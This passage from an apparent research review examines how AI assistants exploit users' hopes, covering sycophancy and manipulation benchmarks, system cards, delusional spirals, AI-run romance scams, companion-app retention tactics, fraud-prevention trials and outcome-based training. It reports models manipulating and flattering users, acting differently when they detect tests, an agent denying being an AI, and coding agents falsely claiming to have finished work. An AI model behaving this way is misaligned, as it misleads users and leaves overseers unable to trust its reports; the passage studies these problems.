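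In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used conversations instead. They ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career, with GPT-4o playing a user with a set personality and weaknesses. After four rounds, another copy of GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150 points for manipulation. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so manipulation doesn't simply rise with ability. Sycophantic feedback was among the three most common tactics, while flat denial of facts never occurred in 13,000 conversations.

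These scores may not reflect how the models treat ordinary users, because each scenario includes a hidden instruction that sets the model's main objective. The judge also read the private reasoning each model wrote before replying, so manipulative reasoning could raise a model's score even if it never reached the user.

Sycophancy tests are narrower. Most check whether a model's answer changes when the user reveals an opinion, or how often it sides with a user who is wrong. A model could pass many of these tests by disagreeing with everyone. An assistant that called every fund a bad investment would have saved Marta's £30,000, but it would be useless to someone considering a sound fund. A good test therefore needs some cases where the user is right and some where the user is wrong.

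### What do the latest system cards report?

AI companies publish system cards that describe their tests of new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The summary doesn't quantify either change, so readers can't tell whether the model became better at judging when to agree or just less agreeable.

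The autumn cards bear on the question less directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model's performance on tests of user wellbeing as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18 and was less likely to add needlessly judgmental caveats. These results overlap with sycophancy but don't measure it, since a model could avoid encouraging dependence and still tell Marta that her plan was sound. OpenAI also warns that its tests for under-18s consist of unusually hard cases, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use. Because each company runs its own tests, we can't use the cards to rank their models.

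Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In its automated audits, Anthropic checks for this with tools that read a model's internal states. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The direction of that change matters for sycophancy, because a model that has learned that evaluators reward candour may be more candid in a test than with Marta.

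### What can simulated users show?

With simulated users, researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply and control exactly what each user reveals. They can also let a model behave in ways that would be unethical with real people. Simulation is therefore a good way to test whether a model will exploit a want that a user reveals.

Simulating participants is less good at showing how often a model uses such tactics. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with an AI playing the participant, and Gemini's use of the eight tactics more than doubled compared with the conversations with real people, to 64.5% of messages under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

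Simulated users are least reliable for showing whether manipulation works. In CogManip, the more a model manipulated, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages (one for each of 13 models in five kinds of scenario). The DeepMind experiments with real people did not find such a clear relationship. In CogManip, the same judge seems to have scored both manipulation and resistance, so it may have marked users as less resistant partly because the conversation looked manipulative. GPT-4o, which simulated the user, may also have been playing the part of a manipulated person.

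Resistance is the wrong thing to measure when a model exploits a want. Yue and colleagues define resistance as keeping one's independent judgement and original boundaries. It fell sharply with emotional blackmail (−0.81) but much less with sycophantic feedback (−0.33). We would expect this difference if flattered users are hearing what they hoped to hear and so have little to resist.

### A study built around hopes

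None of the experiments described so far measured what people hoped was true and then tested whether that hope made them easier to deceive. The following design is an illustration with entirely invented numbers.

The researchers first ask people how much they would like something to be true, such as that a certain supplement helps with joint pain, and separately how likely they think it is. The two answers can differ. Marta, for example, might have hoped the fund was sound while suspecting that it wasn't.

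Keeping them apart also keeps researchers from underestimating the danger of welcome falsehoods. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed 602 people deceptive AI-written arguments and found that the arguments changed opinions much more when they contradicted what people already thought. This may be partly because the opinions of people who already agree have less room to shift. Researchers who recorded only changes of opinion might therefore conclude that welcome falsehoods are the least dangerous kind.

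Next, each participant reads one randomly chosen claim, which is either true or false and either fits or opposes the participant's hope. The researchers have already checked that people with no stake in the matter find the true and false claims about equally plausible. Each participant then says whether they accept the claim.

| | Accepted when it fits the hope | Accepted when it opposes the hope | Difference |
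|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| True claims | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Hope raises people's acceptance of false claims by 25 points. It also raises their acceptance of true claims by 5, perhaps because people accept good news of any kind more readily. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a 20-point increase specific to false claims. People accept true claims 40 points more often than false ones when the news is unwelcome but only 20 points more often when it is welcome, so hope halves their ability to tell the two apart.

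People already accept close to 100% of true claims, which leaves less room for an increase, so the comparison is worth repeating with odds. When a claim fits what a person hopes, the odds of accepting it are multiplied by about 2.8 if it is false and about 1.3 if it is true, so the effect on false claims is still about twice as large.

The number of people needed in each of the four groups is roughly

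n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σp(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people in a group who accept the claim, Σ means adding up p(1 − p) for all four groups, and d is the excess to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the excess if it is real. For an excess of 20 points, the sum is 0.815 and n is about 160 people per group, or 640 in all. Detecting an excess of 5 points would take about 2,600 people per group, or more than 10,000 in all, which is about as many as in all nine DeepMind experiments combined. Researchers could use fewer people if each person judged several claims, provided the analysis allowed for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other.

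So far, the design measures how susceptible people are to falsehoods they would welcome. To find out whether a model exploits this susceptibility, the researchers replace the fixed claims with a conversation. In a randomly chosen half of the conversations, they tell the model what the person hopes for. Propensity is how often the model makes false claims that fit the hope, and efficacy is how often people accept them. If a model made such a claim in 10 out of 100 conversations, and people were 20 percentage points more likely to accept it because it fit their hope, about two more people in every 100 would end up believing something false.

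### Asking again later

Marta gave her thumbs-up within a minute. To test whether people like her would still approve once informed, researchers have to ask more than once. They could ask right after the conversation, again after telling people what information the model had, and a third time once the outcome is known. The second answer matters most because it comes before good or bad luck can affect the person's view of the advice.

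A test would also need a comparison group with an honest adviser. Suppose that approval of an agreeable assistant falls from 90% to 50% when people learn what it left out, while approval of an honest one falls from 70% to 65%. The drops are 40 points and five points, so about 35 points of the agreeable assistant's approval depended on people not knowing what it left out. The agreeable assistant would also have scored higher on the first rating, which is the one preference training uses. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions only within a single session. The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues is closer to this design because it let people choose again after they learned about the promotion.

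Some people will defend the adviser whatever they learn, as some fraud victims do. The researchers could ask an informed outsider to judge the same advice and compare the two judgments. They would also have to follow up with people who stop replying, since those who lost the most may be the least willing to talk about it.

### Does the model treat gameable users differently?

A model that exploits only a few users can look harmless on average. If 2% of users can be exploited, a random sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Researchers therefore have to include such users on purpose.

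Researchers could measure this exploitation with matched prompts, which contain the same question and facts and differ only in what the user reveals. One user says they have always trusted the assistant and really want to go ahead with the plan. Another says they will check everything with an accountant. The researchers would also vary the facts, as in the two tests of Marta's assistant, to distinguish targeting from incompetence.

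Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fund's accounts are bad and the assistant warns 90% of wary users but only 60% of hopeful ones. When the accounts are healthy, it gives a false alarm to 10% of wary users and 5% of hopeful ones. The gap is 30 points in the first case and five in the second, so hopeful users lose 25 points' worth of warnings they needed. The assistant may well speak more gently to someone who has set their heart on a plan, but the test should measure only whether it gives the warning.

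Such a test needs no human subjects and can run thousands of times, which makes small gaps detectable. But a model may recognise the matched prompts as a test. A company could check the results against real conversations by comparing how often its model warns users who have rewarded agreement with how often it warns users who haven't. Because those conversations are private, the company would need users' consent and strict limits on who could read them.

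### How far can an experiment go?

Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment. They invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, put only a few dollars at stake, and debriefed everyone with a video and a compulsory quiz. In the policy experiments, they also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could discover that the groups didn't exist. This also prevented participants from looking up what Gemini told them, which people at home can do.

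In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people take advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. They measured short-term changes in belief to avoid doing lasting damage. This is a reasonable compromise, but a brief change of opinion is far less serious than losing a pension. Researchers also have the least right to exploit the strongest wants. For example, they could not ethically offer a dying patient a false cure to see whether hope made it more convincing.

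An experiment can avoid some of this by removing exploitation instead of adding it. A company could give a random group of its existing users a more candid version of its model, leave the rest with the ordinary one, and ask both groups months later how their decisions turned out. Nobody would get worse advice than they were already getting, unless the candid version was too discouraging. Once the results showed that the ordinary version was harming people, the company could hardly justify leaving anyone with it, so it would have to decide in advance when to stop the experiment.

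## Which wants are the most exploitable?

Researchers have studied how AI exploits people's wants one setting at a time. Some have looked at romance scams, and others at delusions, anxiety or computer programming. None of these studies compares several wants directly, so any ranking is an inference from separate pieces of evidence. Five criteria make it easier to see where that inference could go wrong:

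- how strong the want is and how many people have it
- how cheaply words alone can seem to satisfy it
- how late the person learns the truth
- how reluctant the person is to check
- whether seeming to satisfy the want earns a model good ratings

The first four matter to any fraudster, but the last matters only for a model that developers train on approval. It depends partly on the third, because people can mark down a falsehood only if they discover it before they rate the answer, and Marta discovered it too late.

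Six wants stand out in the research: to be approved of or proved right, to have company and love, to get money or be rescued from hardship, to be reassured, to feel important or chosen, and to have a task finished.

### How often do real conversations go wrong?

The broadest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

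False beliefs were the most common severe risk, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and fewer than 1% of those about software. Most often, Claude agreed too emphatically with what the user already believed, and it seldom invented anything.

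These figures measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but the scale had only four levels.

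The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then felt that "it wasn't me". Users tended to mark Claude down only for harm they had noticed.

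Training on preferences doesn't have to make this worse. The researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to questions designed to elicit risky replies. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. Although users seemed to like risky answers, selecting with this model neither raised nor lowered their share much.

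### Being approved of or proved right

Nearly everyone wants to be right, and a model can seem to satisfy this want with one sentence. Cheng and colleagues found that people also rate a model more highly when it does this. In the conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied, users asked questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, which users rarely objected to.

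If an AI wrongly tells a user that they were right in a quarrel, they may never find out. Investors in a fraudulent fund eventually find out when it stops paying, but a friendship can end without anyone establishing who was at fault. Checking is also unpleasant, because the person best placed to correct the user's account is usually the one they quarrelled with.

The harm to each person may be small, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot made people's decisions more moderate even though it flattered them mildly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, three weeks of stronger flattery had only modest effects.

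### Feeling important or chosen

With a chatbot's encouragement, some people come to believe that they have made a great discovery or have a special mission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One person was told that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light.

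These beliefs are hard to test, and the chatbot sometimes explained away evidence against them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a similar pattern among users who thought they were prophets or the targets of surveillance. Some tried to check their beliefs by asking "am I crazy?", but they were asking Claude, which was misleading them, and it replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot's agreement can make even someone who weighs evidence perfectly logically increasingly sure of a false belief. In a simpler, invented example, a woman gives her theory a 1% chance of being right and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a right theory as with a wrong one. If she treats each agreement as independent evidence, each one doubles her odds. After ten, they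 have gone from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, and she is 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever she said, its agreement isn't evidence, and she should still give the theory a 1% chance.

In the published model, restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't end it, probably because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention.

We can't tell from the 19 logs how common such spirals are, because many of the participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily without harm, so the grand language may partly have resulted from the delusions rather than caused them. The Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people harmed in this way, has documented almost 300 cases. That is very few among hundreds of millions of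 users, but the count probably leaves out people who still believe in their mission, since they have no reason to report being harmed.

Newer models seem less prone to reinforcing delusions, but not free of the problem. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, one rater described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions throughout a conversation, while another saw GPT-5 calm a user down. But GPT-5 sometimes appeared to endorse a conspiracy theory just before correcting it. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and found the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals.

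### Company and love

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks before proposing a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust, almost entirely by text. All 34 insiders interviewed after mid-2024 said their operations used ChatGPT every day.

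The researchers then tested whether AI could build that trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that made typing mistakes, paused before replying and denied being an AI. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, or ten people, and the human persuaded 18%, or four. Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

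One volunteer, who called the AI "my new friend", had suspected it wasn't human and asked, but believed its excuse that it was typing between work projects. Someone who enjoys a friendship has little reason to keep asking whether it is real.

The trial is weaker evidence about love than it may seem. The conversations were platonic, and the researchers told volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were not professional scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

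Companion apps offer company openly, and their makers usually earn more when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after a short chat, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained an attempt to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, had no such replies.

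The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They later showed similar replies to a separate group and asked how inclined people would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Inclination to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
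| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The most effective reply, "one more thing", exploited curiosity rather than loneliness, and curiosity accounted for much of its effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and in a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Most of these replies therefore come closer to overriding a want than to exploiting one.

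Of the five manipulative replies, the one that appealed most directly to attachment kept people for the shortest time and made them much more inclined to quit. But the participants were paid and had known the bot for only 15 minutes, so they had little attachment to exploit. Moore and colleagues studied people who were attached to a chatbot. In those people's logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, though such messages may result from deep involvement as well as cause it.

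The want for company also differs from the others because words can sometimes satisfy it. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness. An AI companion exploits this want when it pretends to be human, or when it claims to love or need someone in order to keep them talking.

### Money or rescue from hardship

Almost everyone wants money, but a persuader can't satisfy that want for long with words alone. The scammers Gressel and colleagues studied show victims false profits on a bogus investment site, and often let them withdraw a little real money. When a victim tries to take out the rest, the site invents fees or freezes the account. Anyone promised money can test the promise by trying to spend it, and flattery can't change the result. But people often run this test only after they have paid, as Marta did.

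The insiders said syndicates keep this stage for their most skilled human staff, and the trial stopped before it. The closest evidence about AI comes from the DeepMind finance experiments, in which Gemini got more people to stake a £1 bonus. Assistants that give financial advice may be a greater risk than automated scammers, because a firm could steer customers with the kind of sponsored recommendations that worked for ebooks.

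Fraud research suggests that victims differ little from other people in their general desire for money. Hardship may matter more, since someone about to lose their home can't easily wait for a second opinion.

### Reassurance

A worried person wants to hear that a lump is harmless or that the door is locked. Reassurance is often true and helpful, but even true reassurance can harm people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), whose unwanted fears drive them to repeat rituals such as washing and checking. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance brings only temporary relief and prevents people from learning that what they feared wouldn't have happened. In the standard treatment, people face what frightens them without performing the ritual and learn that no disaster follows.

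*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that chatbots could undermine this treatment. A relative who has answered "Are my hands clean?" five times will get tired or refuse to answer again. A chatbot keeps answering, and its replies are immediate, sound certain and address the exact fear. No study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with recovery. Zaboski and colleagues base their argument on the similarity between AI reassurance and reassurance from relatives, which often makes symptoms worse.

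Some people with OCD have noticed the problem themselves. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) quotes an online post by someone who found a chatbot harder to resist than a search engine because "I can ask it anything and get reassurance". One person's chatbot stopped answering questions that sought reassurance, while another's encouraged the compulsions.

Other people may not know that this is happening. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, which also surveyed young adults, found that 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 92% found it at least somewhat helpful and 63% had told nobody. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 64% of the people who were in therapy at the time hadn't told their therapist. Both surveys cover advice of every kind, and much of it may have been good.

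Reassurance is a poor fit for the criterion that people are reluctant to check. People who crave it check constantly, and the checking helps to keep the fear alive.

### A finished task

Someone who gives a long job to an AI agent wants it done and would rather not check the work afterwards. The agent can seem to satisfy that want by reporting that it has finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. The study counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

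By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted faults, compared with 32% for agents that looked at every file.

Nobody had pressed the agents to lie or given them an opinion to agree with. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, because claiming to have read hundreds of files takes far less effort than reading them. If graders see only the final report, such training would encourage the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training causes the false claims.

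They also designed their tasks to bring the behaviour out, since simpler tasks didn't do so reliably. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined real programming sessions instead. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of cases, users had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Resolving each problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

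A false report may therefore please users only until they discover it is false, which programmers often do as soon as the program fails. Researchers can easily miss falsehoods that nobody discovers. For example, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, counts only problems that developers objected to. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems overselling their work mostly on larger and harder tasks. If so, people are most easily misled about the work that is hardest for them to check.

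### Does the want matter more than the person's circumstances?

People who want the same thing can react in opposite ways to the same source. In a 2016 study cited in *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious health advice from AI, people who were very anxious about their health felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while less anxious people felt relieved.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues tracked four circumstances: being vulnerable (for example, because of a crisis or isolation), being emotionally attached to the AI, depending on it to get through the day, and treating it as an authority. As each became more severe, conversations generally became riskier, and the risks more often led to visible harm. Part of this link may come from the method, because the same AI model judged both the circumstances and the risks from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. For example,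 a person who hands over decision after decision to the assistant is likely to count both as dependent on it and as at risk.

In fraud research too, traits and circumstances are better than motives at predicting who loses money. But personal differences hardly mattered in the experiments on flattery. One explanation is that the number of people a tactic can reach depends on the want it exploits, and how badly each person is hurt depends on their circumstances.

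About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. If such conversations were ten times as likely as others to end in harm (a figure invented for illustration), they would still account for only about 3% of the harmful conversations, though that 3% might include most of the tragedies.

Circumstances can also create wants, as when losing a job makes money urgent. For reassurance, rescue from hardship and feeling chosen, a person's circumstances probably matter more than the want itself, since most people with a mild version of these wants come to no harm. The want itself probably matters more for approval and finished work, because people don't need to be in a crisis to enjoy being right or to dislike checking a long report.

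### A tentative ranking

The grades in the table show how many of the five criteria each want clearly meets. Feeling chosen loses one point because the intense form of the want seems rare. Company loses one because nobody in these studies measured how it affects ratings. Reassurance loses one for the same reason and another because people who crave it check so often. Finished work loses two because users often discover the truth quickly and resent it. Money loses three because words can't satisfy the want for long, high stakes give people a reason to check, and the effect on ratings is unknown.

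Weighting the criteria equally is a simplification, and the criteria don't measure how much harm results. Ranking the wants by size of loss could put money and the desire to feel chosen at the top, and approval near the bottom.

| Want | Grade out of 5 | Main evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be approved of or proved right | 5 | Randomised experiments on flattery, and users' ratings of Claude | Small effects over several weeks |
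| To feel important or chosen | 4 | Chat logs analysed by Moore and colleagues | Only 19 people, all of whom reported harm |
| To have company and love | 4 | Week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues | Only 22 people, platonic chats and a harmless request |
| To be reassured | 3 | Clinical argument by Zaboski and colleagues, and posts by people with OCD | No test of whether reassurance from AI slows recovery |
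| To have a task finished | 3 | File reviews by Smyth and colleagues, and reports from real programming sessions | Tasks designed to bring out false claims |
| To get money or be rescued | 2 | Research on fraud by humans | Little evidence on AI beyond stakes of £1 |

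## What reduces the exploitation of wants?

Some remedies make people harder to exploit, some change how developers train models, and some restrict what companies may sell. Researchers have mostly tested ways of teaching people, because governments, banks and charities have warned the public about fraud for decades.

### Can people learn to recognise fraud?

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested a short lesson on nearly 2,000 American adults. Some watched a three-minute video about five tactics common in investment fraud, including the promise of phantom riches. Others read the same information, and a control group got no lesson. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to invest in two fraudulent offers and a genuine one.

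| | No lesson | Text | Video | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight afterwards | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | |
| Genuine offer, straight afterwards | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | |
| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lesson cut interest in the frauds by about 40% and had much less effect on interest in the genuine offer. Six months later, the lesson alone made no detectable difference. People who had also received a reminder after three months were still 9.5% less interested in the frauds than those who had no lesson. Almost all of that benefit was among people in the upper two thirds for mental ability or financial knowledge. Even with a reminder, people found the frauds more attractive than the genuine investments, probably because a fraudster can promise whatever people want.

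Practice seems to teach people to spot scams better than advice does. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, had people judge whether six messages were real, then showed them which clues to look for. In a later test, the trained group judged 8.9 out of 12 messages correctly, compared with 8.1 for an untrained group. Written tips and existing official warnings made no detectable difference. The gain from practice was 1.1 messages after about three and a half days and half that after about eleven and a half days. In a separate test after four weeks, it was no longer statistically significant. The training covered messages from the US Social Security Administration. It also helped people judge emails from Amazon and the Red Cross, but not text messages.

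*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) reports longer-lasting gains in a trial with 3,000 people in India. People who spent 15 minutes playing a game that simulates scams became better at spotting scams than people who watched awareness videos, and they were still better 21 days later. Both groups also became warier of genuine offers, such as cashback, but this had worn off by then. The researchers don't seem to have retested the untrained group, so the later results are less certain.

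A warning about the same scam that people later face can fade faster than a warning about a different one. In an experiment summarised in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, volunteers telephoned past fraud victims to warn them. Two or four weeks later, another caller offered, for a $279 fee, to help them apply for a government grant. A warning about this scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. A warning about a different scam still helped at four weeks, though it tended to make people sceptical without getting them to refuse.

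Most public campaigns are much less intensive than these lessons. In September 2020, a Danish bank sent customers over 40 a message warning them about callers who pretend to be from the bank, the police or the tax authorities. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) found no sign that the message reduced fraud. The study included only 247 victims, so it could have missed a small benefit.

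All these trials concern crime, but similar lessons may help people resist lawful businesses that exploit their wants. In *The effect of a brief intervention video on gambling advertising resistance*, people who watched a short video about the gambling industry's tactics took up slightly fewer promotional offers over the following month.

### Warnings at the moment of payment

A warning that appears just as people pay doesn't rely on their memory, but many ignore it. According to the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), a committee report for the American consumer regulator, people get used to warnings and stop heeding them. Some fraud victims saw signs in shops about gift-card scams, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs. Of the 17 Chinese victims whom Wen and colleagues interviewed, nine had seen a warning when they paid, and two of those nine asked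 the scammer about it.

Better wording can make fraud warnings more effective. On Alipay, a Chinese payment service, Wen and colleagues compared the usual "Beware of Fraud" message with two new ones that warned people their payment might be a scam, described likely tricks and said they might not get the money back. The fraud rate was 46% lower with one new message than with the usual one, and 29% lower with the other. (These percentages are calculated from the published rates, which don't match the larger improvements the researchers state.) But the new messages also put off some people making safe payments, and the share who went ahead fell from about 95% to between 90% and 91%.

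### Loss, delay and a second opinion

The Office of Fair Trading's report advises people who get an unexpected offer to ask "How much could I lose here?" instead of "What's in this for me?" It cites research in which people who thought about losses were less inclined to notice only the information that favoured saying yes. The question probably works best when the possible loss is large. The man who sent £12 towards a prize of £5,800 knew exactly what he could lose and thought the gamble was worth it. The report's other advice, that nobody ever wins against a scammer, would have helped him more.

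Waiting should help when a craving clouds someone's judgement, because cravings fade. In a field test described in the FTC review, people who learned about fraudsters' tactics and the value of waiting and checking were later much less likely to respond to a fraudulent offer, but it isn't clear how much the advice to wait contributed. Shoppers in the EU and the UK have a legal right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but this cooling-off period is little use against a seller who has disappeared. Stopping the money before it leaves is more useful, and UK banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while they investigate.

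The FTC review also suggests that having someone else to talk to helps, perhaps because that person isn't caught up in the emotion. But many victims hid their plans from the people most likely to object, so people may need to arrange this beforehand, while calm. For instance, someone could ask a bank to tell a relative about any large transfer. Planning ahead has worked in at least one trial, in which people who had devised their own way of ending a sales call responded less to a later test call.

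### What carries over to an assistant that people use every day?

Learning to recognise tactics is unlikely to help much. Someone trained to notice phantoms, deadlines and false authority would have found nothing suspicious in the answer Marta got. Even among the fraud victims surveyed for *In their own words*, 78% had noticed nothing to suggest a scam. Among those who thought the fraud could have been prevented, the most common response was that they should have looked for information. Marta did look for information, but she got it from the assistant.

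General warnings would probably fail too. If every answer carried a note that the assistant may flatter users, people would soon stop reading it, and telling people that advice came from an AI didn't make flattery less influential. A warning that appears only before a large and irreversible decision, like the new Alipay messages, is more likely to work.

The question about losses carries over best, because people can ask it without suspecting their adviser. Marta could have asked the assistant what would have to happen for her to lose all £30,000, and whether the accounts showed any sign of this. An assistant that had learned to please people would then be answering someone who wanted to hear about the risks. It might exaggerate them, though, and nobody seems to have tested this.

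Sleeping on the decision might have calmed Marta, but she still wouldn't have known what was in the accounts. Another person could have told her, as long as that person didn't depend on the same source. Suppose the assistant fails to warn 40% of hopeful users about a bad fund, and an accountant misses the problem 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 8% of cases. If the accountant relies on the same assistant, both could miss it in up to 20% of cases. At that upper limit, Marta would be no safer than with the accountant alone.

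### Rating advice after the outcome

Preference training uses quick verdicts, such as Marta's thumbs-up. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to use verdicts that people would give later. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their ratings, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. In their main test, the chatbot works for a shop and can see the full details of three products, which the customer can't. The training has four steps:

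1. A simulated customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about the products, then buys one or none.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, and the customer finds out whether the television has 8K.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares two such visits and picks the one with the better service, knowing how each turned out.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

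An ordinary evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that guess more favorable by sounding optimistic. If the evaluator instead sees a simulated outcome, the chatbot gains nothing from false optimism, because the outcome depends on which television the customer bought, whatever the chatbot said about it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

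When the judge rated the service immediately, customers' satisfaction rose during training but the true value of their choices fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the judge knew the outcome, satisfaction and true value both rose. Then 200 people shopped with one chatbot or the other.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | True value of the choice | Regret rate |
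|---|---|---|---|---|
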